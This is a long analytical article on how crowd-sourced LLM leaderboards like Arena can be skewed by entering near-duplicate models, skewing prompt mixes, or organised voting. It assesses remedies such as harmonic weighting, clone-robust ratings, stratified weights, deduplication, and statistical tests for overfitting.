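Entering near-identical models works because, when each model gets a single score, its rank depends on which other models are entered. When every pair of models meets equally often, ranking by Bradley–Terry scores gives the same order as ranking by average win rate against all the other entries, which is equivalent to the Borda count in election theory. Suppose B beats A in 55% of their battles, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 52%.

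| Model | Average win rate with one C | Average win rate with two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52.5% | 55% |
| B | 53.5% | 53% |
| C | 44% | 46% |

B beats both other models head to head and comes first. Adding a second copy of C puts A first, although the votes between A and B haven't changed. If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, this could happen only by chance, because the stronger of two models would do better against every opponent. More votes reduce the luck that developers can exploit by entering clones, but they don't prevent this reversal, because the win rates in the example are already exact.

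Fleisig and colleagues tested the attack on Arena's public dataset of about 106,000 battles from 2024, which covers 55 models. For each target, they searched for the third model whose copies would help it most, added up to ten copies of that model along with copies of its battles, and recalculated the ranking. One model rose from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places. As in the cloning simulations, models just below a crowded group moved most easily.

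The 15 places probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. The dataset has only about 70 battles per pair, so chance can shift a win rate by six percentage points. Searching for the best of 54 possible third models tends to find one that the target was lucky against, and copying that model's battles ten times repeats the luck, whereas a real copy would collect new votes. The ten copies also made up 15% of the entries in that dataset, but would make up only about 2% on a leaderboard with 427 models.

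The attacker also has to get the copies listed. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 was open to any publicly available model, but Arena later limited its leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". If "first-party" means that a model's own developer has to submit it, a provider can't enter copies of a competitor's model. It can still enter its own weaker models, which may work well for this purpose.

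### Effects of a model's relatives

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that battles between related models were more one-sided than the models' scores predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. They attribute this to people judging two similar answers on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably.

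A strong model can therefore win more often against a weaker sibling than against an unrelated opponent with the same score as the sibling. Across different sizes of one model generation, the log-odds of a win were 1.26 times what Bradley–Terry predicts when ties are left out. Related models also tie more often, and the ratio falls to 1.10 when each tie counts as half a win, as in Arena's scoring. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so one or two siblings don't distort it much. A provider that entered dozens might gain more.

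Fleisig and colleagues looked for such effects in the existing ranking by removing one family of models at a time. A family's presence moved some other models by one to four places. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher because other Claude models were in the data, and one version of Google's Gemma gained two places from other Gemma models. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also found that removing an influential model can reorder many others. An arena can therefore change its ranking just by retiring old models.

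### Harmonic weighting

Preventing providers from submitting many similar models at once would be a simple defence against strategic nomination. Fleisig and colleagues also propose changing the scoring, based on a voting system used in Nauru, where a voter's first choice earns 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Under ordinary Borda counting, a candidate loses the same number of points for each step down a ballot.

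For an arena, they first rank the models by how many others each one beats head to head. A win by the model in place r then gets the weight

(1 − β) + β / r

and the software fits Bradley–Terry scores to the weighted wins. With β at 0 every win counts fully, and with β at 1 a win by the tenth model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. Copies of a low-ranked model then do less damage when they beat a rival.

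| β | Largest gain from nomination | Average gain | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

The last column converts the published rank correlations into swaps among the 1,485 pairs in the data. Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A setting of 0.5 lowers both gains and disturbs the ranking half as much, so it may be the better compromise.

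Another drawback of the weighting is that scores no longer give the odds of winning a battle, if the weight depends only on the winner's rank, as the description suggests. With β at 0.75, a win by the tenth model counts 0.325 times as much as a win by the first. If the two models split their battles evenly, those battles alone would put the first about 195 points ahead.

### Counting copies once

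A more direct remedy is to make copies share the influence of one entry. In the example with A, B and C, counting each copy of C as half an opponent would restore the original averages and put B back in first place.

Election theorists call the general property independence of clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines clones as a group of candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Removing one clone must not change whether an outsider wins, and a clone may win only if another member of its group would win if that clone were removed. The voting rule Ranked Pairs has this property. So does Nash averaging, under which repeated entries don't change the other ratings, according to *Deviation Ratings* (2025).

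Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) designed a version for arenas in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a prompt and two others choose competing models. The ratings come from a balanced outcome of the game, in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. The method for selecting that outcome makes copies of a model split one share of the weight. Each rating measures how much a player would gain or lose by switching to that model, so readers can't convert it into odds of winning as they can with an Arena score. Liu and colleagues tested the method with an AI judge's preferences instead of human votes.

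Treating copies as one entry doesn't remove the random variation in their votes. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports a simulation that added eight near-copies to eight AI agents. Ranking errors generally rose across the methods it compared, though ranking sixteen agents is also harder than ranking eight.

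## Skewed prompt mixes, and how prompts can be weighted

A ranking also depends on which prompts people type. Apart from its adjustment for how often models meet, an arena's fit gives every vote the same weight, so a model's win rate is an average over all kinds of prompt:

overall win rate = sum over all kinds of (share of prompts × win rate on that kind)

The average win rate depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the models, and visitors control the mix. Anyone who submits more prompts of one kind shifts the average in favour of the models that are good at it, even if every vote is honest.

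Suppose models A and B have met in 1,000 battles, 100 of them on mathematics. A won 70% of the mathematics battles and 47% of the rest, or 493 in all, so B leads by about five rating points. Supporters of A then enter mathematics prompts until the two models have met in another 100 mathematics battles, voting each time for the answer they find better. A wins 70 of these and now has 563 wins out of 1,100, or 51.2%. Neither model has changed, but A now leads by about eight rating points.

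### Raising a model with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. They tested it on the same dataset of about 106,000 battles they had used for strategic nomination. For each of the 55 models, they found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Some models rose by as many as 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with extra battles in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with extra battles in Croatian. Adding as few as 500 prompts shifted some ranks.

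As with strategic nomination, luck probably explains much of the largest rises. The team accepted any language with at least 20 battles. In 20 battles among 55 models, the average model appears less than once, so its rank in that language can depend on a single vote. Adding 10,000 copies would repeat that vote hundreds of times. The team also found that models whose best language had fewer battles tended to rise further, which supports this explanation.

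The team also grouped prompts by skill, using Arena's labels for complexity, creativity, domain knowledge and mathematics, and models rose by up to 14 places. If these groups contain more battles than the rarer languages do, this result is better evidence that the method works than the language result. Skewing prompts by skill would also be harder to spot, because a surge of creative prompts looks less unusual than a surge of Croatian ones.

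The number of added prompts needed to skew a leaderboard grows only in proportion to its size. When the team varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, adding the same share of prompts had about the same effect, or a slightly larger one. At that proportion, 500 prompts in their data correspond to about 44,000 on Arena's text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes.

A provider launching a new model might need far fewer, because the model's score depends only on battles since it joined. If a tenth of all prompts since then suit the model, about a tenth of its battles will use such prompts, no matter how many votes the arena collected before.

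Skewed prompts can also affect later benchmarks. If researchers build a fixed test from an arena's prompts, as they did with Arena-Hard, the test will favour the same kinds of model as the arena's ranking.

### Dishonest votes

Organised groups can also vote for a chosen model regardless of the answers. In simulations with up to 10,000 such votes, Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 20 places. They suggest requiring voters to log in with verified accounts and checking for accounts whose votes almost always help one model. Daily vote limits for each account would also help, because groups would then need more people.

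Arena has a filter for unusual voting patterns, and its changelog describes another for conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. The second filter affects fewer than 4% of votes. Both work less well when a group spreads its votes over many accounts or mixes them with honest ones. They would also do little about strategic prompting, in which each vote is sincere. Addressing that requires changing how much each prompt counts.

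### Removing duplicates

Arena's simplest correction, introduced in May 2024, is to discard some of the votes on very common prompts. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes cutting each of the most common 0.1% of prompts to 25 occurrences. This affected about a thousand prompts, mostly greetings, and removed 8.6% of the votes.

In July 2025 Arena widened the rule to the most common 0.5% of prompts. The software converts each prompt into a short code, called a hash, that is the same for identical prompts, and counts how often each hash appears. It keeps a limited number of votes for each very common prompt and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes. Arena doesn't give the limit. In January 2026 it began removing duplicates from its text-to-image and video leaderboards too.

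This stops "hello" from having a large effect on the scores, but it misses most other kinds of repetition. A reworded riddle normally gets a different hash, so each version counts separately until that version becomes common. A prompt that one visitor enters 20 times in an afternoon would have stayed below the 2024 limit. A person prompting strategically can also avoid duplicates entirely by writing thousands of different questions about mathematics.

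A stricter rule could also use text embeddings to catch rewordings, but a loose threshold would discard useful votes on requests that are merely similar.

### Separate leaderboards

Another remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each kind of prompt. Extra mathematics prompts then add votes to the mathematics ranking without changing the rankings for coding or writing.

The Hard Prompts leaderboard, which Arena introduced along with its first duplicate rule, was an early example. Li and colleagues had a Llama model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, such as whether the prompt needs specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. About 20% met at least six, and the new ranking used only votes on those prompts. Llama 3 8B was roughly level with an older GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind it on hard ones. A reader who saw only the general ranking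 would have overrated the smaller model for demanding work.

Arena added eight leaderboards for occupational fields in November 2025, along with an Expert leaderboard that uses only 5.5% of prompts. In August 2026, Arena wrote that a single ranking by performance was no longer enough for AI agents, because people give them such varied work.

Separate leaderboards don't protect the overall ranking, which still pools everything and attracts most of the publicity. They also have fewer votes. On a leaderboard with 5.5% of the votes, a model's confidence interval would be about four times as wide as on the full one, and a small group of people could shift the model's score more easily. Someone could also skew the mix of prompts within a category, for example by asking only about geometry.

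Very small categories can also make models look more specialised than they are. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to Arena votes for individual languages, language families, and combinations of language and task. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average across the language families. Grok 4, one of the five, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

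But the team kept any group with at least 50 votes. In a group that small, each of the 52 models appears in about two battles on average, so chance alone would scramble the order. The team also judged each ranking by how well it predicted the votes used to fit it, which makes rankings based on few votes look more accurate than they are.

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the overall ranking with a handful of rankings. Five of them covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for one overall ranking. A vote is covered if at least one of the five gives the winner a high enough probability. This test is easy to pass, because a ranking with wide gaps and its exact reverse would together cover nearly every vote without helping anyone choose a model. So the 96% doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

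### Fixing how much each group counts

An arena can use stratification to limit the effect of a skewed prompt mix while keeping a single overall ranking. It sorts the prompts into groups and decides in advance what share of the score each group will supply. If a group's share is W and it has N votes, each vote gets a weight of W / N. Doubling the number of votes in the group halves the weight of each, so the group's total influence stays the same.

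In the example with models A and B, the arena could fix the share of mathematics at 10%, where it stood before A's supporters arrived. These are the results after the extra prompts:

| Method | Weight of mathematics | A's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts equally | 18% | 51.2% | A, by 8 points |
| Share fixed in advance | 10% | 49.3% | B, by 5 points |
| Both groups count equally | 50% | 58.5% | A, by 60 points |

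A ranks first under pooled scoring, but B returns to first place under the fixed share. The extra votes still improve the estimate of each model's mathematical ability, but they no longer increase the weight of mathematics in the overall score.

Giving both groups equal weight has the opposite effect, because it treats mathematics as half of what people want. Fleisig and colleagues suggest equal weights as a defence against strategic prompting, but whether equal weights help depends on the groups. Moondra and colleagues found 116 languages in their data. If each counted equally, English would supply less than 1% of the score, and a provider could gain most by training for languages that hardly anyone on the site uses. Attackers could also target the rarest languages, where a few votes would decide the result for the whole language.

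Equal weights make more sense when the organisers choose the tasks. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks AI agents by how well they play games, gives every game the same total weight so that the games with the most records don't dominate. In this ranking, the number of records for a game doesn't measure public demand for agents that can play it.

Changing the weights often makes little difference when nobody has tried to skew the mix. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on building data dashboards, using an AI judge. Giving each topic equal weight swapped the ranks of only a DeepSeek model and a Gemini model, whose confidence intervals already overlapped. Leaving out one topic at a time never moved a model by more than two places. A leaderboard could publish checks like these to show readers which leads depend on the mix.

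A new model needs a further adjustment. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the whole archive but 30% of the prompts since the model's launch. Weights calculated from the archive would barely change, so mathematics would still supply about 30% of the evidence on the new model. To correct this, the arena has to balance the groups within each model's own battles, for example by scoring every model separately in each group and averaging those scores using the fixed weights.

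The policy that Arena published in April 2026 mentions no weights for kinds of prompt.

### Wider confidence intervals

Stratification makes scores less precise when it gives a lot of weight to groups with few votes. If ten groups share 10,000 votes, with 5,500 in the largest and 500 in each of the others, weighting them equally makes the overall confidence interval about 35% wider than under pooled scoring. If 480 votes then move from one of the smaller groups to the largest, leaving the smaller group with 20, the interval is more than two and a half times as wide as under pooled scoring. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the group with 20 votes.

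Arena saw a similar effect in July 2025, when it gave less weight to frequently sampled models and more to rarely sampled ones. According to its changelog, intervals widened and Arena expected more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model.

The loss is small when the fixed shares are close to the actual ones. In the example with A and B, fixing mathematics at 10% widens the interval by only about 2%, compared with about 21% for equal weights. An arena can also merge very small groups, but people can then skew the mix within the merged group.

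### Smoothing across similar prompts

Stratification needs boundaries between groups, but a prompt about the history of algebra could belong in either history or mathematics. In an appendix, Fleisig and colleagues propose a method without boundaries, called kernel smoothing. A kernel is a formula that measures how similar two items are, and here each item is a prompt together with one model's answer. The score of an answer becomes a sum over all the items in the data:

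smoothed score of an answer = sum of (strength of the model behind each item × similarity to that item)

Strength here means e raised to the model's usual Bradley–Terry strength, so it is positive. The predicted chance that one answer beats another is the first answer's smoothed score divided by the sum of both scores. Very similar items therefore share evidence, and Fleisig and colleagues expect each additional vote in a crowded area to have less effect than the one before, though they haven't tested this on data.

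A simple case suggests that the method may not do enough. Suppose the data contain one battle repeated n times, and the two answers have a similarity of k. The number of copies multiplies both smoothed scores, so it cancels out of the predicted probability. But the fit still adds up n identical penalties, so the repeated battle counts n times as much as a single one in estimating the strengths. Smoothing reduces the effect of each copy, but it doesn't make later copies count for less than earlier ones. In a full dataset, the copies would also affect predictions for nearby battles, which might produce the expected result, but checking this would require an experiment.

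The choice of similarity measure also matters, because two answers to the same prompt usually have a lot in common. If k is close to 1, the method predicts a result near 50% however much the models differ in strength, and the votes are then weak evidence of which model is better.

A simpler approach would keep the Bradley–Terry formula and divide each vote's weight by the number of similar prompts, counting partial matches as fractions. A hundred near-identical prompts would then count about as much as one unusual prompt, but people gaming the leaderboard could respond by varying their prompts more.

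### Ratings that ignore repeated prompts

Liu and colleagues designed their game-based ratings to handle repeated prompts as well as repeated models. They were partly concerned about how pooled scores affect the models providers build. In a simulation, they repeatedly added a new model that would top the current ranking. The new models specialised in whichever skill was most common among the prompts when ordinary ratings were used, but improved across a wider range of skills with game-based ratings.

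In Liu and colleagues' game, the player who chooses the prompt scores higher when the two competing models' answers differ clearly in quality. Prompts that separate the strongest models therefore get most of the weight. The game has many possible balanced outcomes, and the method picks one by starting from an even spread over the prompts. If one prompt appears once and another appears nine times, an ordinary even spread would give the repeated prompt 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead measure the spread in a way that recognises copies, so each distinct prompt starts with 50%.

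They tested this with 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, by adding copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Under ordinary ratings, the model fell well down the table once they had added 250 copies. Under the game-based ratings it stayed first even with 500. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers.)

The guarantee covers only exact copies. When the team slightly altered the copies' results, the game-based rankings changed gradually, even with a thousand copies. But the alterations were at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, much smaller than the differences between real prompts on one subject. A thousand different mathematics questions would produce different results and wouldn't count as copies, so the test doesn't show that the method resists strategic prompting.

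The method also needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. With eight judgments per pair on each prompt, 17 models and 500 prompts require 544,000 judgments. An arena usually has one vote on one pair for each prompt, so it would need an AI judge to fill in the rest. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts, far fewer than Arena has. Concentrating the weight on a few prompts also creates a new way to game the ranking, because anyone who found an unusual prompt that separated the leading models could have much more influence than under pooled scoring.

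### When frequent prompts deserve more weight

Some repetition reflects what people want from a model. If a million people ask for help with spreadsheets and ten ask about medieval seals, a general ranking should give spreadsheets more weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes directly against the spirit of voting theory, in which two people with the same opinion count as two votes.

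This is a good objection to treating every distinct prompt equally, but it doesn't justify counting every submission, because a thousand requests from one visitor are much weaker evidence of demand than a thousand requests from different visitors. An arena with verified accounts could limit how much each person adds to the weight of any one group of prompts. Popular requests would still count for more, and strategic prompting would be harder, although a large enough number of people could still shift the mix.

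Even an accurate count measures demand only among the arena's visitors, who may ask more riddles than people who use a model at work. An average over either group would be of little use to a company choosing a model for its lawyers. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) can build a ranking for a particular user. It estimates a separate set of model strengths for each prompt, then combines them over any chosen collection of prompts, such as the user's own chat history. The ranking depends on how accurate those estimates are. A public leaderboard would also still need a default mix of prompts.

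Whoever sets that default can change the order at the top. In the example, A and B tie when mathematics supplies about 13% of the score, so someone who wanted A to win would only need to argue for 15%. Some of the companies Arena ranks are also its customers, so it should publish the groups and weights before it collects the votes, and disclose any later change to the software that sorts the prompts. In October 2025 Arena changed its Coding category to exclude prompts that merely looked like code, and applied the change to old votes as well. The new labels were more accurate, but under stratification such a change could move the overall scores too.

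Fixed weights also go out of date as people's use of AI changes. An arena could update them slowly, for instance by setting each group's weight to its average share of prompts over the past year. If mathematics rose from 10% to 18% of prompts for one month, its weight would rise only to about 10.7%. The weights would fully reflect a lasting change in demand within a year, but anyone trying to skew the ranking would have to keep submitting extra prompts for months.

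## Tests that detect overfitting to an arena

Changing how prompts count can limit gaming in future rankings, but it doesn't show whether a model already on the leaderboard has overfitted. Researchers have to test for that by comparing the model's results across prompts, across leaderboards or over time. Each comparison also picks up differences unrelated to gaming, and several need more votes than a new model has.

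### Repeated and fresh prompts

If a provider trained on old arena prompts, its model should do unusually well when visitors enter them again. The test takes four steps.

1. Choose a cut-off date, ideally the last day on which the provider could have added data to the model's training.
2. Mark each later prompt as repeated if it has a near-duplicate from before that date, and as fresh if it has none.
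3. Calculate the model's win rate on each group, allowing for the strength of its opponents.
4. Do the same for other models, and see whether this one gains more than they do from repeated prompts.

The last step matters because repeated prompts differ in kind from the others. In the battle log that Chen and colleagues analysed, voters marked both answers as bad in 11.1% of votes on very common prompts, compared with 17.7% on the rest. Some models may be better at common prompts such as greetings and riddles without having trained on the arena's copies.

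Steps 3 and 4 can be combined by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + r(d_A − d_B)))

Here r is 1 for a repeated prompt and 0 for a fresh one, and each model's d is its extra strength on repeated prompts. Only differences between the d values matter, so each model's d is meaningful only relative to the others.

LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?*, from May 2024, describes a simpler test. Meta's Llama 3 70B had risen quickly to the top of the English leaderboard, and LMSYS wanted to know whether repeated prompts had helped. It looked for duplicates in the model's battles against five other leading models, using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in wording. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates. Removing them changed Llama 3's win rate by 1.4 percentage points against one model and by less than 0.6 against the other four.

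Comparing all the battles with the deduplicated ones makes any effect look small, because most battles are in both sets, but LMSYS's counts also let us compare the removed battles directly with the kept ones. Leaving out ties, Llama 3 won about 49.2% of the 634 battles that LMSYS removed and 49.6% of the 4,981 that it kept. The difference has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so a true advantage of more than about four percentage points on the duplicates is unlikely. Even a four-point advantage would have added only about three points to Llama 3's Arena score.

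This is good evidence that near-exact repeats didn't explain Llama 3's rank. It is weaker evidence about training, because LMSYS looked for duplicates within the same set of battles, not for matches with prompts from before Llama 3's release. LMSYS also kept the first copy of each prompt.

LMSYS also checked whether a few people who voted often had skewed the result. Llama 3's win rate was 54.3% when every voter counted equally, compared with 54.1% when every vote counted equally.

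### How many votes the comparison needs

For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is

√(0.25 / repeated votes + 0.25 / fresh votes).

If 20% of prompts are repeated, 3,000 votes include 600 on repeated prompts and 2,400 on fresh ones, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 2.3 percentage points. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.4 percentage points.

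| Votes | Standard error | Difference found 80% of the time | What that difference adds to the Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points | about 9 |
| 30,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | about 3 |

With 3,000 votes, a provider could therefore gain several rating points from repeated prompts with little risk of detection. Adjusting for opponents and for people who voted more than once would make the estimates even less precise.

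Testing many models also produces false alarms. If someone ran the test on all 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard and none had overfitted, about 21 would still fail at the 5% level. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would require a difference of almost nine percentage points at 3,000 votes.

A provider can also overfit in ways this test doesn't detect. If it matched its training data to the arena's mix of subjects, or generated synthetic prompts in the same style, its model would improve on fresh prompts too.

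### Comparison with other leaderboards

If a model's gains in the arena don't carry over to other tests, its Arena score should be higher than its results on those tests would predict. To check for this, researchers fit a line relating the two kinds of score across a group of models and look for models far above it. They should leave the suspected model out of the fit, because it would pull the line towards itself.

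*Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of AI models for audio, offers one way to fit such a relation. It predicts people's overall satisfaction with a model as a weighted sum of the model's scores on individual test questions. It uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so helps when there are many questions and few models. The study uses these predictions to save the cost of asking people, but the same method could identify models that people like more than the test scores predict.

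Benchmarks differ widely in how well their scores match people's ratings. In the *RSI Arena* experiment, Huang and colleagues compared people's ratings of ten assistants trained by AI agents with the assistants' scores on each benchmark. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, on which an AI judge rates chat answers, and 0.77 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT, it was 0.10 and −0.30. With only ten models, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so neither mathematics benchmark gives a usable line for predicting ratings from scores.

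Even a benchmark that correlates well with Arena scores can predict them with large errors. If the correlation is r, predictions typically miss by √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 60 points, predictions from a benchmark with a correlation of 0.73, the figure for all the *RSI Arena* benchmarks together, would typically miss by about 41 points. At a correlation of 0.95, they would miss by about 19. A model that had gained 20 points through overfitting wouldn't stand out in either case.

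Arena-Hard also had a high correlation, 0.85, but it is a poor check for overfitting because training on arena data can raise a model's Arena-Hard score too, as it did in the fine-tuning experiment by Singh and colleagues. Someone who compared the live arena only with Arena-Hard could see both scores rise and wrongly conclude that the model had not overfit.

Another human-preference platform is a closer match, because it also measures what people like in open-ended answers. But if voters on both sites prefer long answers, a model tuned for length will do well on both. Comparing ranks instead of scores also produces false outliers. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) estimated each model's plausible ranks from Arena's public dataset of about 140,000 battles. The ranges for the models in second to eighth place largely overlapped. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was seventh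 but could have been anywhere from second to eighth, so a move from third place on one site to seventh on another may be due to chance.

The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring* predicts each model's score from its release date and looks for outliers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,455 against a predicted 1,384, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 1,418 against 1,375. The post also reports that both models did badly on SpiralBench and in tests of whether a model reinforces users' delusions, and suggests that voters may reward persuasive answers over correct ones. That is plausible, but the comparison with release dates is weak evidence for it, because any model that was unusually good for its time would also beat its predicted score. Two examples also can't show that persuasiveness raises scores in general.

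An assistant that is less popular than its benchmark score suggests can also have an innocent explanation. One *RSI Arena* assistant had the best AIME 2026 score, but the habit that earned it that score also left people with short or forced answers. The other assistants would have looked suspiciously popular for their AIME scores because people disliked this one's answers.

### Scores before and after release

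If a provider tests several variants privately and picks the luckiest, that variant's score should fall once new people vote. The test compares the variant's score from its private trial with a score based only on new votes, using the same scoring method and, as far as possible, the same opponents.

One launch is rarely enough to detect overfitting. With 3,000 votes before launch and 3,000 after, the standard error of the change in score is about nine points. The best of 50 identical variants would drop by about 14 points on average by the earlier calculation, or about 11 according to Arena. A drop of that size could easily be chance. Across 20 launches, the standard error of the average drop is about two points, so an average drop of 11 points would be very unlikely to be chance.

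The drop measures only luck, so it can't show whether a variant that arena voters really do prefer is any better for other people.

Outsiders can't see the first of the two scores, because Arena shares the results of private tests only with the provider. But they can estimate a fresh score from changes in the public one. Suppose a model appears with 1,520 points from 3,000 votes and later has 1,512 points from 9,000. If the score behaves roughly like an average, the 6,000 new votes alone would give

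(9,000 × 1,512 − 3,000 × 1,520) / 6,000 = 1,508 points,

a fall of 12 points, with a standard error of about eight. This works only if all the earlier votes date from before the release, and if neither Arena's method nor the mix of opponents has changed in the meantime.

Arena publishes its leaderboard as a daily dataset, which makes such calculations possible. A ready-made chart may not be suitable. For example, *Arena AI Model ELO History*, which draws on that dataset, plots a single line for each laboratory's highest-rated flagship, so a jump may only mean that a different model has taken the lead. Scores from before and after October 2026 also aren't comparable on one of Arena's leaderboards for AI agents, because the company changed how it detects and scores failed commands that month, according to its changelog.

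### Entering the same model twice

The other tests depend on knowing how much a score varies by chance. A provider can measure this by entering one model under two labels and comparing the results, as Cohere's researchers did with Aya Vision.

One pair of identical entries gives a poor estimate of the typical noise in scores, because the two can score the same by luck when noise is high, or far apart when it is low. With one pair, a standard 95% interval for the typical noise runs from less than half the observed value to more than 30 times it. With twenty pairs, it would run from about 25% below the observed value to 45% above. Entering that many would use up many visitors' votes, which is why Singh and colleagues entered only two copies of their model.

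Simulations, such as the one in *Feedback on Figure 7*, are easier to run, but they include only the kinds of noise their makers build in. The scores of real entries may also vary because the same person votes several times, or because a news event brings different voters to the site for a week.

Chen and colleagues found signs of such weekly effects in their study of "both are bad" votes. When they allowed votes in the same week to be correlated, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points. Choices between two answers may be less affected. Researchers can check this with public data by dividing one model's votes by week, fitting each week's votes as if they belonged to a separate model, and seeing whether the scores differ by more than their intervals predict.

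If the scores of two identical entries differ by more than the published intervals allow, the intervals are too narrow, and a gap that looks like gaming may be ordinary noise. Comparing identical entries can't reveal overfitting, because both would have overfitted equally.

### Decay as prompts change

A model fitted closely to the prompts of one month should lose ground as the mix moves on. To test this, researchers follow the same pair of models over time and estimate

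chance of winning = the pair's own average + β × months since release.

A negative β means the model is doing worse over time against an unchanged opponent. The test requires that the makers of both models have left them unaltered. A dated version from a provider or a model with published weights qualifies, but a model listed under a name such as "latest" does not.

Chen and colleagues ran a test close to this one with 106 frozen models. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 percentage points a month (standard error 0.13), which rules out an average change of more than about two points in either direction over the 7.4 months of data. In the first months after May 2023, the share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level. This is consistent with decay, but few people were voting then and the arena had few models.

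A flat average can hide decay in particular models, so a test for overfitting needs a separate β for each model and enough votes to estimate it. With 2,000 decisive votes in the first month and 2,000 in the last, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a fall of about 4.4 percentage points (roughly 31 rating points) or more.

Researchers also have to avoid mistaking stricter voters for weaker models. Of the 18 frozen models with the most data, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time in the pairs that included them. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's general change in these votes from pairs that didn't include the model, and subtracted it. This reduced the average increase from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month, and only three models still had a significant increase.

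Comparing scores over time can mislead for a similar reason. In its July 2025 study, Arena compared scores from different periods by fixing an old Mixtral model at 1,114 points. If new prompts suited Mixtral less, every other model would seem to have improved. The difference between two other models' scores avoids this problem because the shift affects both scores equally.

Changes to the website can also look like decay. Gemini models, for example, did worse in the follow-up rounds that Arena added in its May 2025 redesign. The drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the previous round's winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. An analyst comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rates before and after the redesign might have blamed stale training data when the model was actually having difficulty continuing another model's conversation. Comparing only first-round votes would remove that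 effect.

A real decline may come from a change in what visitors ask for rather than from overfitting. A model that is excellent at English essays will lose ground if more visitors write in Russian and ask for code. If the decline disappears when the later votes are weighted to match the earlier mix of languages and subjects, the change in prompts is the more likely cause.

### Influence audits

Researchers use influence audits to find how few votes they would have to change to alter a ranking. They estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove or reverse the most influential votes, and refit the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

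In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing five chosen votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes, or reversing three, put a different model first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues had needed to remove only two votes from a dataset of the same size. Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the smallest set, so these counts are upper limits on the number of votes needed.

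The two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect the fit more than most votes do, but for a model with 5,000 battles, removing one raises its score by only about a sixth of a point. If removing two votes changed the leader, the top two models must have had almost equal scores.

A model that barely overtakes another hasn't clearly beaten it, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues also looked for changes that would reverse two models' order and leave no overlap between their confidence intervals. They tested this at one boundary in each of seven datasets, and it took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order alone. In the Arena data, moving the 23rd-place model above the 22nd took two removals, while separating their confidence intervals as well took 19.

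These results measure how fragile a ranking is, and a ranking can be fragile without any gaming. For example, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games from a historical dataset was enough to swap the top two teams. Conversely, a model that had gained 50 points through overfitting might easily pass an audit, because its lead would no longer depend on a few votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues warn against treating low robustness as evidence that the data are invalid, and suggest reporting results more cautiously or collecting more votes.

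The tiny percentages in these studies also make the rankings look more fragile than they are, because most of an arena's votes don't involve either of the models being compared. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points. Removing about 85 of Carbon's wins would close the gap. Those wins are less than 0.001% of all votes on the leaderboard, but 2% of the 4,262 votes involving Carbon.

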